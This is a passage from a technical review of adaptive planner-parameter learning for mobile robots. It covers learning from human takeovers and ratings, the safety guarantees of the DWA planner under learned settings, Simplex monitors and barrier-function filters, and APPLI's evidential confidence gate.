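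More encouragingly, the same row shows that User 1's demonstration in Environment 2 cut the time in Environment 3 by 19 seconds before anyone had taught the robot anything there. Most of the improvement in the corridor came from that earlier demonstration, and hardly any from the new teaching.

After Environment 4, the software used the policies that people had taught to train a single network, APPLR2, in simulation. For each taught policy, it found the BARN courses where that policy beat APPLR1. On those courses, the taught policy chose all the settings at first, and the probability that it chose them fell gradually to 0 during training. This let the reinforcement learner learn from good examples before it had to find its own. APPLR2 picks settings without a library.

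The average time on BARN fell only from 24.7 seconds to 24.0. The gain was larger in Environment 4, where APPLR2 took 81.6 seconds, compared with 103.4 for APPLR1. APPLR2 was slower there than APPLE, probably because it also had to do well on hundreds of simulated courses, while User 3's ratings concerned only Environment 4. Xiao and colleagues didn't report a control that trained for longer without the human lessons, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

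One cycle on one robot shows that the methods can work together, but not that a robot keeps improving over many cycles. It also doesn't show whether later lessons spoil earlier ones, because the researchers did not go back and test APPLE's policy in Environments 2 and 3. The evidence for corrections and ratings is narrow throughout, since every physical trial used a Jackal with the DWA planner, usually with five runs per condition. A researcher intervened for APPLI and gave the ratings for APPLE, and researchers know what the robot can do and which mistakes its settings can fix. The journal article doesn't describe the numbered users of the cycle.

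### Corrections that retrain the whole driver

In most research on learning from corrections, a neural network issues the motion commands without a planner, and each correction becomes training data for the network.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) argues that errors can compound when a network copies an expert. Suppose the network errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. One error can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, where further errors are more likely, so over T steps it can make up to T²ε mistakes. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

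In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the network drives, and an expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. These answers are added to the training data, and the network is retrained. Repeating this trains the network on the situations that its own errors produce. Under the method's assumptions, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of time steps, T, instead of T².

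People are bad at labelling actions when they aren't driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over and keep full control until the danger has passed. Only the takeovers become training data. The method is close to APPLI but without the rewinding, so the network learns how to recover from trouble as well as how to avoid it.

The method also needs more data. Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 labelled actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, their network never collided or left the road. A network trained only to copy human driving collided once and left the road six times, though the researchers warn that there was too little driving to establish statistical significance. They also say the method is unsuitable where a human can't spot danger and react quickly.

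Retraining everything has a further risk, which shows up clearly in a test by He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*. Their network steers delivery robots along pavements from a single camera. In simulation, an automatic expert took over whenever the robot strayed, and the researchers used the takeovers to tune the network in several ways. Each version then made 300 trials:

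| Tuning method | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22% | 28% | 46% |
| HG-DAgger | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Preferences, free to drift | 29% | 50% | 18% |
| Preferences, held near the original | 55% | 31% | 14% |

HG-DAgger reduced collisions, which presumably prompted many of the takeovers. But the network also lost much of its ability to stay on the pavement, and overall it succeeded less often than before. The best version treats each takeover as a comparison in which the expert's path was better than the one the network had proposed. It raises the score of the better path and penalises any drift from the original network's behaviour. Without that penalty, the same method did worse than no tuning. On real pavements, tuning of this kind cut the share of the distance driven under human control from 2.0 to 1.2 per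 cent.

APPLI provides similar protection more simply. Each takeover adds a row to a table without changing the others, and the robot returns to the default when no row fits. The classifier can still pick the wrong row, but an engineer can read a bad setting and delete its row, which isn't possible with a retrained network.

Newer work on whole-policy learning, mostly with robot arms, aims to learn more from each correction or to need fewer corrections. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when its situation is unfamiliar or it is likely to fail, so nobody has to watch it constantly. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the human's commands with the robot's during a correction instead of switching abruptly between them. It beat HG-DAgger by at least 30 percentage points on two real manipulation tasks, and it sped up data collection in a user study.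 *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) relabels the robot's earlier runs with the actions that a later, corrected policy would take. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses human takeovers to train a large model to fold clothes, and treats the falling rate of takeovers as a sign of when to stop collecting them. APPLI could use the same stopping signal unchanged.

None of these experiments compares a retrained network with APPLI on the same robot and course. APPLI clearly needs less data, having used four short drives, but a person can teach the networks a wider range of things.

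### Lessons that no setting can hold

Suppose the Jackal is driving down an empty corridor with a puddle in the middle that the laser scan doesn't show. A person takes over, slows to 0.40 metres per second and steers round the puddle, turning at 0.3 radians per second first one way and then the other. With any reasonable setting, DWA would drive straight on, because the scan shows a clear route.

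The search for settings still returns an answer. At each moment of the swerve, a top speed of 0.50 gives a squared error of 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.10, and a top speed of 0.40 gives 0.30² = 0.09, so the search picks the slower setting. It can't remove the remaining 0.09, because no combination of values for the eight parameters makes the planner swerve. The robot therefore learns to drive slowly in corridors like this one, but it still drives through the puddle. The remaining error would be a useful warning, but APPLI uses the error only to choose between settings. Its confidence measure doesn't help either, because it measures whether the robot recognises the place, not whether the setting reproduces the human's correction.

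The guarantee for DAgger contains a term for this problem. It bounds the cost of the learned policy by

cost of the expert + u T ε_N + a constant

where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the later cost, and ε_N is the error of the best policy that the learner could possibly represent. For a large network ε_N may be close to zero. For "DWA with some setting of eight parameters" it may not be, and no amount of correction reduces it. (The theorem doesn't cover APPLI directly, because it assumes a smoothly curved loss and DWA's loss jumps.) A better way of choosing settings doesn't remove this limit. The vision-language model that Lu and colleagues trained still acts only through a planner's parameters.

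An expert adjusting the parameters directly would soon notice that none of them helped with the puddle. *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) trains a network on this kind of direct adjustment. Experts retuned a robotic wheelchair's planners by hand in different scenes, in 53 recorded sequences for TEB and 56 for DWA, and the network learned to produce similar settings. The method doesn't have to infer settings from motion, but it needs people who understand the planner, a requirement that corrections and ratings were meant to avoid.

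Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied lessons that don't fit on a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm's software could learn how much to care about the distance to the table, but had no notion of keeping the cup upright. When people pushed the arm to level the cup, ordinary learning read the pushes as opinions about the table, and the arm began to oscillate. Their solution estimates how well the software can explain each push and scales the lesson accordingly:

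θ ← θ − α p (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

Here θ holds the cost weights, α is the step size, and each Φ is the sum of the known features, such as distance to the table, along a path. p is the probability that the push concerns one of these features. If p is 1, the robot learns fully from the push, and if p is 0, it ignores the push. Ignoring the push doesn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright, but it prevents the robot from learning something false.

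The check fails when a concern the software can't represent coincides with one it can. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the cup away from their own bodies, but the software had no way to represent distance from a person. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the software was able to take into account. For those paths, it inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

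Even a correction that fits can be ambiguous, because one movement changes several features at once. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who steers away from traffic cones and also changes lane as a result. A system that learns only from the steering adjusts the weights for both. In QuickLAP, the driver can add "Stay far from the cones!", and a language model identifies which weights the correction concerns. In simulated driving and arm tasks, this cut the error in the learned weights by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from the movement alone. Spoken hints might help APPLI too, but only with the weights it already has.

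Before a robot can learn about puddles, its planner needs a new feature that measures them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets typed corrections change which features a robot arm's software represents, as well as their weights. Participants taught it preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics, though the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance and showed the motion only in simulation. On the Jackal, an engineer would have to add a sensor that detects water and a costmap layer that penalises it before a takeover could teach the robot to go round.

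## Do the planner's safety limits still hold when a learned component sets its parameters?

Xiao and colleagues don't directly test their claim that an APPL stack inherits its planner's safety. They compare travel times, reasoning that a robot that gets stuck or hits something also takes longer. But a collision and a harmless halt can produce the same travel time. Whether the claim holds depends on what each parameter does inside the planner.

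### Choosing from a safe set

Suppose that S(x) is the set of commands that are safe in situation x, and that the planner always picks the command in S(x) with the lowest cost J:

G(x; θ) = argmin J(a, x, θ), over every command a in S(x)

If the parameters θ appear only in the cost J, learning can change which safe command the planner picks but can't make it pick an unsafe one. Even if a network outputs random cost weights, the planner still picks a safe command, though it may be useless.

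*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) relies on this argument. Its proof leaves out DWA's scoring of commands and shows that every command that reaches scoring is safe, so the result holds for any cost function, learned or not. The proof also covers the case where DWA finds no safe new command. A robot that started in a safe state can then brake along its previous curve, which has already passed the check.

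If θ also changes S, the guarantee depends on the setting. A longer list of candidate commands does no harm if a fixed check still examines each one. The danger comes from parameters that alter the check itself or the margin around it. Sorted this way, the eight parameters that APPL tunes, plus three that it leaves alone, look like this:

| Parameter | What it changes | What that means for safety |
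|---|---|---|
| Weights on obstacle cost, route and goal | The cost only | Every setting is safe if the check is sound |
| Top speed, top turn rate | The candidate commands | The check still applies to each candidate |
| Number of speeds and turn rates tried | The candidate commands and the computing time | A slow search delays the robot's reaction |
| Inflation radius | The cost near obstacles, and which gaps the global planner treats as passable | A small value leaves less room for error |
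| Look-ahead time, acceleration limits, robot outline (not tuned by APPL) | The check itself | The guarantee depends on the value |

The inflation radius is the hardest parameter to classify. DWA checks the robot's outline against the obstacles themselves, so a smaller radius doesn't permit contact, but it does remove the penalty for passing close to them. One takeover in the APPLI trials produced a radius of 2 centimetres, down from the default 30. With a radius that small, a 5-centimetre error in the robot's estimate of its position can make it hit a wall that its path just clears on the map.

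APPL's search for settings doesn't account for what the parameters mean, so it reduces clearance with no more restriction than when it changes a route preference.

### The stopping check

The rule that Fox and colleagues built into DWA, that the robot must always be able to stop, amounts to a speed limit. A robot moving at speed v with braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If the nearest obstacle along its path is d away, its speed must therefore satisfy

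v ≤ √(2 × d × b)

If an obstacle is 0.5 metres ahead and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the check limits its speed to √(2 × 0.5 × 1) = 1 metre per second, even though the open-space setting that APPLD learned allows 1.59 metres per second. At 2 metres from the obstacle, the check would allow 2 metres per second, so the learned maximum becomes the tighter limit. Raising the learned maximum therefore can't make the robot go too fast to stop in time, as long as four assumptions hold.

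The planner can only avoid obstacles that are in its data. A flat laser scan can miss a glass door or a table top above the scanning plane. *A Hybrid Collision Avoidance Method For Mobile Robots* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) describes a method that adds map information to deal with obstacles the sensors can't detect, but it claims to avoid collisions with them only "with high likelihood".

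For the safety limits to hold, the robot's estimated position has to be right whenever the check uses a stored map, and the obstacles have to stand still. The brakes also have to work as modelled. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, it needs 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second instead of 0.5.

The formula also ignores the time between one command and the next. For stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot is safe if it chooses a new curve only when

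d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where A is the robot's maximum acceleration and ε (epsilon) is the longest delay before its next decision. The second term allows for a robot that speeds up throughout the delay and then has to brake from the higher speed. If obstacles can approach at up to V, the required distance grows by

V × (ε + (v + Aε)/b)

which is how far an obstacle can travel before the robot has stopped. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A and b both at 1 metre per second squared, the distances are:

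| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, no delay | 0.50 m |
| Stationary obstacle, delay of 0.05 s | 0.60 m |
| Stationary obstacle, delay of 0.25 s | 1.06 m |
| Person approaching at up to 1.5 m/s, delay of 0.05 s | 2.25 m |

The number of samples affects safety through the delay. If a finer search, like the one APPLD learned for the corridor, lengthens the delay from 0.05 to 0.25 seconds, the robot needs another 46 centimetres to stop, even with the same cost weights and collision rule. APPLD's low top speed in the corridor offsets this, but no rule requires APPLD to pair a finer search with a lower speed.

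Even the last row gives only what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety. The robot never drives into anyone, but it may stop in a doorway where someone then walks into it. They also prove a stronger version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves people enough room to react and stop. This requires still more distance and an estimate of how quickly people react.

Their proofs hold for every value of the symbols A, b, V and ε, but they cover a learned setting only if its values are true of the actual robot and its surroundings. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting b to the braking that the current terrain allows. A learned component that judged the terrain could supply that number. If it mistook ice for tarmac, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the robot, which could not brake as hard as the proof assumes.

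### The version that robots run

The common ROS implementation of DWA (Marder-Eppstein, 2009) differs from the 1997 algorithm. The code in *dwa_planner.cpp* scores each simulated path with seven functions. One discards paths that move into obstacles, but none compares the robot's speed with its braking distance.

DWA's simulation of each command does much the same job. At speed v, a look-ahead time of T covers a distance vT. That is enough to stop in if v²/(2b) is no more than vT, or

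v ≤ 2bT

With b at 1 metre per second squared and T at its default of 1.7 seconds, the limit is 3.4 metres per second, well above the Jackal's top speed of 2. In front of a wall, the ROS version is more cautious than the stopping check. With the wall 0.5 metres ahead, it allows 0.5/1.7, or about 0.29 metres per second, while the stopping check allows 1.

This protection disappears if the look-ahead time T is too short. With T at 0.5 seconds, a robot moving at 1.59 metres per second checks the next 0.80 metres but needs 1.26 metres to stop. The APPL methods keep DWA's look-ahead time fixed. D3DWA and Adaptive Dynamics Planning let a network change it while the robot drives, so their check protects the robot only if the network chooses a long enough time.

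If no path is legal, Marder-Eppstein's code commands zero speed and zero turn. But the rest of the navigation package may then start its recovery manoeuvres, which bypass DWA's search. These manoeuvres led to the Jackal's collisions in the maze corridor.

No published proof described here covers the ROS version of DWA. Mitsch and colleagues proved properties of a mathematical model of DWA and the robot's motion. They cite a separate project that used a proof assistant to show that a C program implements the algorithm's specification, but the ROS version is a different program and uses a different check.

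### Collisions under learned settings

The best evidence on the claim comes from the simulated trials of APPLV, the vision-language model that outputs planner settings. Lu and colleagues recorded the cause of each failure. The table shows the percentages of runs that ended in a collision and that ran out of time, in that order, with each figure covering 900 runs.

| Planner | APPLR | Expert's rules | APPLV, copying only | APPLV, both stages |
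|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 11.9 / 15.0 | 7.5 / 10.0 | 7.5 / 6.4 | 6.5 / 6.3 |
| MPPI | 7.4 / 14.1 | 14.2 / 1.4 | 9.8 / 1.2 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| TEB | 5.5 / 15.3 | 0.6 / 12.8 | 0.8 / 9.2 | 8.9 / 0.7 |
| DDP | 7.9 / 6.7 | 2.4 / 8.1 | 1.7 / 5.7 | 2.0 / 3.7 |

With TEB, the robot collided in about 5 of the 900 runs under the engineer's rules and in about 80 after both stages of training. The success rate still rose, because timeouts fell from about 115 to 6. Almost all of the extra collisions came from the reinforcement learning stage, which reduced timeouts by a similar number. That stage made the robot much faster but barely raised its success rate.

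The reward combines speed and collisions in one total, so enough speed can offset some crashes. The planner was supposed to prevent those crashes regardless of the reward, but TEB didn't. Standard TEB weighs a penalty for low clearance against travel time instead of rejecting every path that comes too close to an obstacle. It therefore has no fixed set of safe paths, and a learned setting can lead it to accept less clearance. This explanation is an inference, because Lu and colleagues don't analyse the rise in collisions. Some of the collisions may also have happened in gaps that the robot had previously avoided.

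With MPPI the effect was the opposite, and collisions fell from 14.2 per cent with the engineer's rules to 7.3 per cent with the full APPLV, although timeouts roughly doubled. MPPI averages many simulated sequences, so it doesn't pick one command from a safe set either, and an average of safe paths can be unsafe. If half of the good paths pass a post on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the post. Parameters that affect this averaging can make MPPI safer or more dangerous.

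DWA has a hard rule against colliding paths, yet it collided in at least 6.5 per cent of runs under every method. The paper doesn't break these collisions down by cause, but map errors, motion that differs from the simulated path and recovery manoeuvres could all contribute. The choice of parameters also matters. On the same courses, DWA collided about 107 times with APPLR's parameters and about 59 times with the full APPLV's.

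These figures show that a planner's safety can depend on the parameters a learned component chooses, since the collision rate in the TEB row varies about fifteenfold. With DWA, MPPI and DDP, the full APPLV collided no more often than an engineer's rules did, though with DWA and DDP the differences are too small to count as an improvement. Lu and colleagues write that their method maintains the "safety assurances of classical planners", but their own results for TEB contradict this.

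### Switching between good settings

Switching between settings during a run can make a controller unstable, even if it is stable under each setting alone. A controller is stable if errors, such as being off the route or pointing the wrong way, die out over time.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose setting A updates the robot's errors at each step like this:

new offset = 0.5 × offset + 2 × heading error

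new heading error = 0.5 × heading error

Setting B swaps the roles of offset and heading error. It halves the offset, and the new heading error is half the old one plus twice the old offset. Each pair in the table gives the offset, then the heading error, starting from 0 and 1 in arbitrary units.

| Step | A throughout | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
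| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |

Under setting A alone, the offset grows at first and then shrinks towards zero, and the heading error does the same under setting B alone. When the settings alternate, each one amplifies the error that the other has just enlarged, and the total error grows more than fourfold every two steps.

A minimum dwell time prevents this by making the software keep each setting long enough for the errors to shrink. In this example, five steps are enough, because each stay then multiplies the total error by at most 0.63. Four steps are just too few. More generally, suppose that under each setting an error can first grow by a factor of up to c and then decays at a rate λ (lambda). A stay of length τ (tau) multiplies the error by at most c × e^(−λτ), which is below 1 if

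τ > ln(c)/λ

With c at 4 and λ at 2 per second, the dwell time must exceed 0.69 seconds. DWA is not a linear system like the one in the table, so finding c and λ for a real robot would take careful measurement or analysis. If the collision check is sound, bad switching will probably make the robot weave or stall rather than crash.

The APPL methods differ in how long they hold a setting. APPLR keeps each one for two seconds. The majority vote in APPLD and APPLI removes a single stray prediction, but it doesn't set a minimum time for holding a setting. If the predictions alternate between "corridor" and "open", a vote over the last five alternates too, because the majority changes with each new prediction. The ROS code locks the configuration while DWA computes a command, so DWA can't mix two settings, but the lock doesn't limit how often the setting changes between commands.

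The robot can also exceed its new speed limit for a moment after switching settings. Suppose the Jackal enters a corridor at 1.59 metres per second and the software switches to the corridor setting, which has a limit of 0.25 metres per second. According to the ROS Wiki, DWA's default acceleration limit is 2.5 metres per second squared. If the robot also brakes at that rate, it needs about half a second and half a metre to slow to the new limit. A dwell time could make this worse by holding the fast setting after the robot has entered the corridor. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot switch to a more cautious setting at once but make it wait before returning to a faster one.

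### Limits on what learning may choose

The simplest remedy is to restrict the range of each parameter. APPLD and APPLE already did this, and an engineer could exclude a 2-centimetre inflation radius by setting a minimum of, say, 15 centimetres. A speed cap is easy to enforce in ROS because the path generator never tries a speed above the configured maximum or above what the robot can reach within one control period.

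Separate ranges miss dangerous combinations, however. A top speed of 1.59 metres per second is fine with a look-ahead time of 1.7 seconds and dangerous with 0.5. A better bound links the two, for example by requiring

top speed ≤ 2b(T − ε)

which also allows for the delay ε. Even then, an engineer has to know b, and ranges tight enough for the worst floor the robot might meet would give up much of the speed that learning provides elsewhere.

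Another remedy leaves the learned settings alone and checks the resulting commands. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The capable controller drives while a monitor tracks the robot's state. If the robot is about to reach a state from which the trusted controller could no longer bring it to safety, the trusted controller takes over.

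In a hybrid autonomy stack, the planner and its learned settings would be the capable controller, and a routine that brakes to a stop could be the trusted one. The monitor could test the distance condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved. They suggest something similar, saying that other planners can benefit from their proofs if software checks each decision against the safety condition while the robot runs. With the numbers above, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would pass the test at 0.70 metres from an obstacle. At 0.55 metres it would fail the test and brake, stopping 5 centimetres short of the obstacle.

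The monitor's conservative limits slow the robot more than necessary, especially in tight spaces. The simplest condition that Mitsch and colleagues prove safe ignores the direction of travel and requires the full stopping distance from every obstacle. A robot driving parallel to a wall 10 centimetres away would have to stop accelerating at about 0.35 metres per second, even with an empty corridor ahead. A less conservative monitor has to account for the robot's curved path, which makes it harder to verify. Stopping is also not always safe, for instance on a road or a steep slope, and a stopped robot still needs a way to start moving again.

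### Barrier functions and a model that adds caution

A Simplex monitor hands over control completely. A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as it has to. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, use a barrier for each obstacle:

h = D² − R²

D is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and R is the sum of their radii plus any padding. The robot is clear of the obstacle while h is above zero. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

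dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α (alpha) is a positive number. The closer the robot is to the obstacle, the more slowly h may fall. For a robot heading straight for the obstacle at speed v, dh/dt is −2Dv, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α(D² − R²)/(2D)

With R at 0.5 metres, it gives these speed limits:

| Distance between centres | Limit with α = 0.6 | Limit with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
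| 1.0 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.06 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Among the commands that satisfy the rule for every obstacle, the filter sends the one closest to what the planner asked for:

u_safe = argmin ½‖u − u_planned‖²

A planned command that already satisfies the rule passes through the filter unchanged. If the filter runs last, no planner setting can bypass it, so the stack again has a fixed safe set, now enforced outside the planner. The stack that won the 2026 BARN competition also included a barrier layer.

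The barrier has its own setting, α, but this one is suitable for a learned component to choose because the guarantee holds for any positive value. Changing α changes which commands are allowed. A larger α lets the robot approach the boundary faster, but the permitted approach speed still falls to zero there.

In AlphaAdj, Chen and Chandra let a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adjust α. From the robot's camera image, the model rates how strongly the robot should yield, from 0 to 1, and a higher rating lowers α. A formula caps α based on the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, and the model can only move α between 0.1 and that cap. For example, with 0.75 metres of clearance at 0.5 metres per second, the cap is 0.2. If the model mistakes a person for a box, the worst result is that α stays at the cap, the value the formula would give without the model.

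This also lets the model run more slowly than the controller. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to produce a rating, while the controller issues a command every 0.0167 seconds using the latest rating. If that rating is more than 1.8 seconds old, the controller uses the cap instead.

In simulation, the robot left 1.55 metres around a person and 1.14 metres around an ordinary object in the same place. Three systems without camera input treated both alike. The extra caution around the person had little effect elsewhere, since the path past the object was only 1.4 per cent longer than with the cap alone. A fixed, cautious α that gave similar clearance everywhere made that path 5 per cent longer.

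The barrier's guarantee does not extend to moving people, because its formula treats obstacles as stationary. With the cap alone, the robot collided with a person who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, even though the barrier was working as designed. AlphaAdj avoided collisions at crossing speeds up to 0.85 metres per second because it had left more room before the person came close. In a cluttered warehouse where a person suddenly started to walk, AlphaAdj had no collisions, while the three other systems collided in every trial.

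Those warehouse results come from selected conditions, so they don't give an overall collision rate. The added safety also depends on a fairly weak signal. The model rated a hospital bed at 0.55, higher than a person at 0.51, and a cardboard box at 0.36. Chen and Chandra report that the separation between people and objects can weaken as scenes get more complex. In an offline comparison, GPT-5.6 separated them far more clearly, with an average gap of 0.80 against 0.14, but it was too slow to use on the robot.

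The filter also simplifies how the robot moves. It computes a velocity that can point in any direction, which the software then converts into a forward speed and a turn rate. A wheeled robot can't move sideways or change its velocity instantly, so its actual motion can differ from the one that satisfied the barrier. Chen and Chandra ran the system on a Jackal, which slowed and steered around a person, but they describe only a controlled encounter and give no collision rate for the physical robot.

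## What happens in an environment unlike the training data?

Learned settings are most likely to be bad where the surroundings differ from those in the training data, a difference roboticists call distribution shift. Limits on speed and clearance restrict the damage a bad setting can do, but they don't correct the setting.

A parameter policy computes θ = π(x), so it can respond only to changes that appear in x. For most of the APPL methods, x amounts to a laser scan and the direction of the route. A new environment may change which scans the robot receives or the effects of its commands. People may also start to want something different from the robot, which changes neither the scans nor the effects of commands.

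### Which changes can a parameter policy absorb?

Policies cope fairly well with new arrangements of familiar obstacles, which change only the scans. APPLR still saved time on new courses, though less than on its training courses, and APPLI's takeovers still helped on a rearranged physical course. These tests are easy because the new courses had the same kinds of obstacles as the old. Lu and colleagues are more critical of the earlier APPL methods, writing that performance degrades "even in qualitatively similar scenarios". More examples of the same kind may not fix this. When Lu and colleagues varied APPLV's training set from 1,500 to 5,500 examples, the model performed best with a moderate number of examples for every planner, then levelled off or got worse as more were added.

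New terrain changes how the robot responds to a command. A wet floor can produce the same laser scan as a dry one, but the robot takes longer to stop on it. A parameter policy can adjust for such a change if the change is detectable from x and the planner has a parameter that can compensate for it. A policy that received an estimate of friction could learn to lower the top speed on wet floors, but the Jackal's policies received none. Sensor errors are harder to adjust for because they corrupt x itself. Errors in the robot's estimated position, for example, may explain why APPLV with DWA did so much worse on the physical robot than in simulation.

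A changed task may not appear in x. Suppose a robot that used to carry parcels down a hospital corridor now carries a tray of open sample jars. The corridor looks the same, so the policy picks the same fast setting, and a check for unfamiliar scans finds nothing wrong. Someone has to tell the software that the task has changed and usually has to teach it again, as Wigness and colleagues did when they recorded four new drives for covert movement.

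### APPLI's confidence gate

APPLI is the only APPL method with an explicit rule for unfamiliar environments. It returns to the default parameters when its classifier has low confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that, at worst, the robot then drives as it did before it was taught.

An ordinary classifier is a poor basis for this rule. Its probabilities always add up to one, so they measure only how well each class fits relative to the others, and one can be high even when no class fits. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) demonstrates the problem by gradually rotating an image of a handwritten 1. A standard network classified the image as a 2 when it was rotated by 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probability each time.

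APPLI uses their alternative, evidential deep learning. For each class k, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which can't be negative. With K classes,

S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

uncertainty = K / S

expected probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / S

With no evidence, S equals K, the uncertainty is 1 and every class is equally probable. The uncertainty falls towards zero as evidence grows. It rose sharply when the digit was rotated beyond about 50 degrees.

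APPLI's threshold for confidence is 0.8. If confidence means one minus the uncertainty, a robot with four takeovers in its library behaves like this:

| Evidence | S | Uncertainty | Confidence | Setting used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for one takeover | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Default |
| 16 for one takeover | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Learned |
| 30 for one takeover | 34 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Learned |
| 15 for each of two takeovers | 34 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Learned, but almost a coin toss which |

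Neither APPLI paper gives a formula for confidence. Both write it as u and require u to be at least 0.8, although u is Sensoy and colleagues' symbol for uncertainty. Taken literally, the rule would apply learned settings only where the classifier had the least evidence, so the researchers presumably meant the reverse. They might also have meant the highest expected probability. That would lead to the same decisions in the first three rows (0.50, 0.85 and 0.91), but the value in the last row is only 0.47, so the robot would use the default settings. The choice of definition matters when a spot resembles two earlier takeovers with very different settings.

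The network learns how much evidence to output by minimising

Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)] + λ × (penalty for evidence on wrong classes)

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p_k is the expected probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards correct answers. The second shrinks as S grows, which encourages the network to output plenty of evidence for examples it can classify. The penalty pushes misplaced evidence towards zero. But APPLI's training examples all come from takeovers, and none of them carries the label "somewhere else". Nothing in the training therefore forces the evidence to be low in a place that the network has never encountered.

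### The 25,200-run study

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in simulation on the 300 BARN courses, with settings learned from the physical takeovers and demonstrations. They ran the default planner and six versions of APPLI 12 times each on every course, for a total of 25,200 runs. The table shows the share of courses on which each version was significantly faster or slower than the default.

| Lessons | Gate | Faster than default | Slower than default |
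|---|---|---|---|
| Two rescues | No | 10% | 50% |
| Two rescues | Yes | 6% | 4% |
| Rescues and improvements | No | 47% | 5% |
| Rescues and improvements | Yes | 44% | 3% |
| Full demonstration | No | 40% | 7% |
| Full demonstration | Yes | 33% | 7% |

The gate mattered most for the robot that had learned only from two rescues. On average, that robot took 31 per cent longer than the default without the gate and was 1 per cent faster than the default with it. This is probably because both rescue settings are slow, and without the gate the robot had to use one of them everywhere, including in open space.

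With the improvements added, the library included a fast setting for open space, so the robot had a reasonable choice in most places even without the default. Wang and colleagues say that the larger sets of lessons made the classifier confident most of the time, so removing the gate made no significant difference. In their comparison for the full demonstration, however, the gated version was significantly slower than the ungated one on 25 per cent of the courses and significantly faster on 10 per cent.

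The study shows that a fallback protects a robot that has had few lessons. It is weaker evidence that the classifier recognises unfamiliar places, because always using the default would have protected the rescue-only robot about as well.

Two statements in the journal article by Xiao and colleagues conflict with its other results. The article reports that, compared with the default, the gated version with rescues and improvements saved 8 per cent of the time on average and the gated full demonstration saved 17 per cent. But it also reports that the version with rescues and improvements was 9.2 per cent faster than the full demonstration, so the two savings are probably swapped. The article also appears to report that the ungated rescue-only robot was significantly slower than the default on 53 per cent of courses, but its table gives 50 per cent for that comparison. In the conference paper,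 the 53 per cent clearly refers to the comparison with the gated version.

### Doubts about evidential uncertainty

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed that for a wide class of evidential methods, the training target doesn't depend on the number of examples. In principle, ten times as much driving data would not make the ideal network's output any more certain. A score of 30 therefore doesn't mean something like 30 similar scans in the training data, though the word "evidence" suggests it. They conclude that the methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that where they work well, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

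This is less of a problem for APPLI than it sounds, because the gate's only purpose is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A more serious, related weakness is that a network that outputs its evidence directly, as in Sensoy and colleagues' method, can produce arbitrary evidence values for inputs unlike the training data. An unfamiliar scan may therefore get a high score, and the gate would then let the planner use a learned setting.

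The 0.8 confidence threshold is also hard to justify. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) argues that such uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. It may indicate that one scan is less familiar than another, but 0.8 has no fixed meaning across networks. Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold empirically, and anyone who retrains the classifier ought to check it again. If confidence is one minus K/S, reaching 0.8 takes evidence of 4K, which grows with the library, from 8 with two takeovers to 24 with six.

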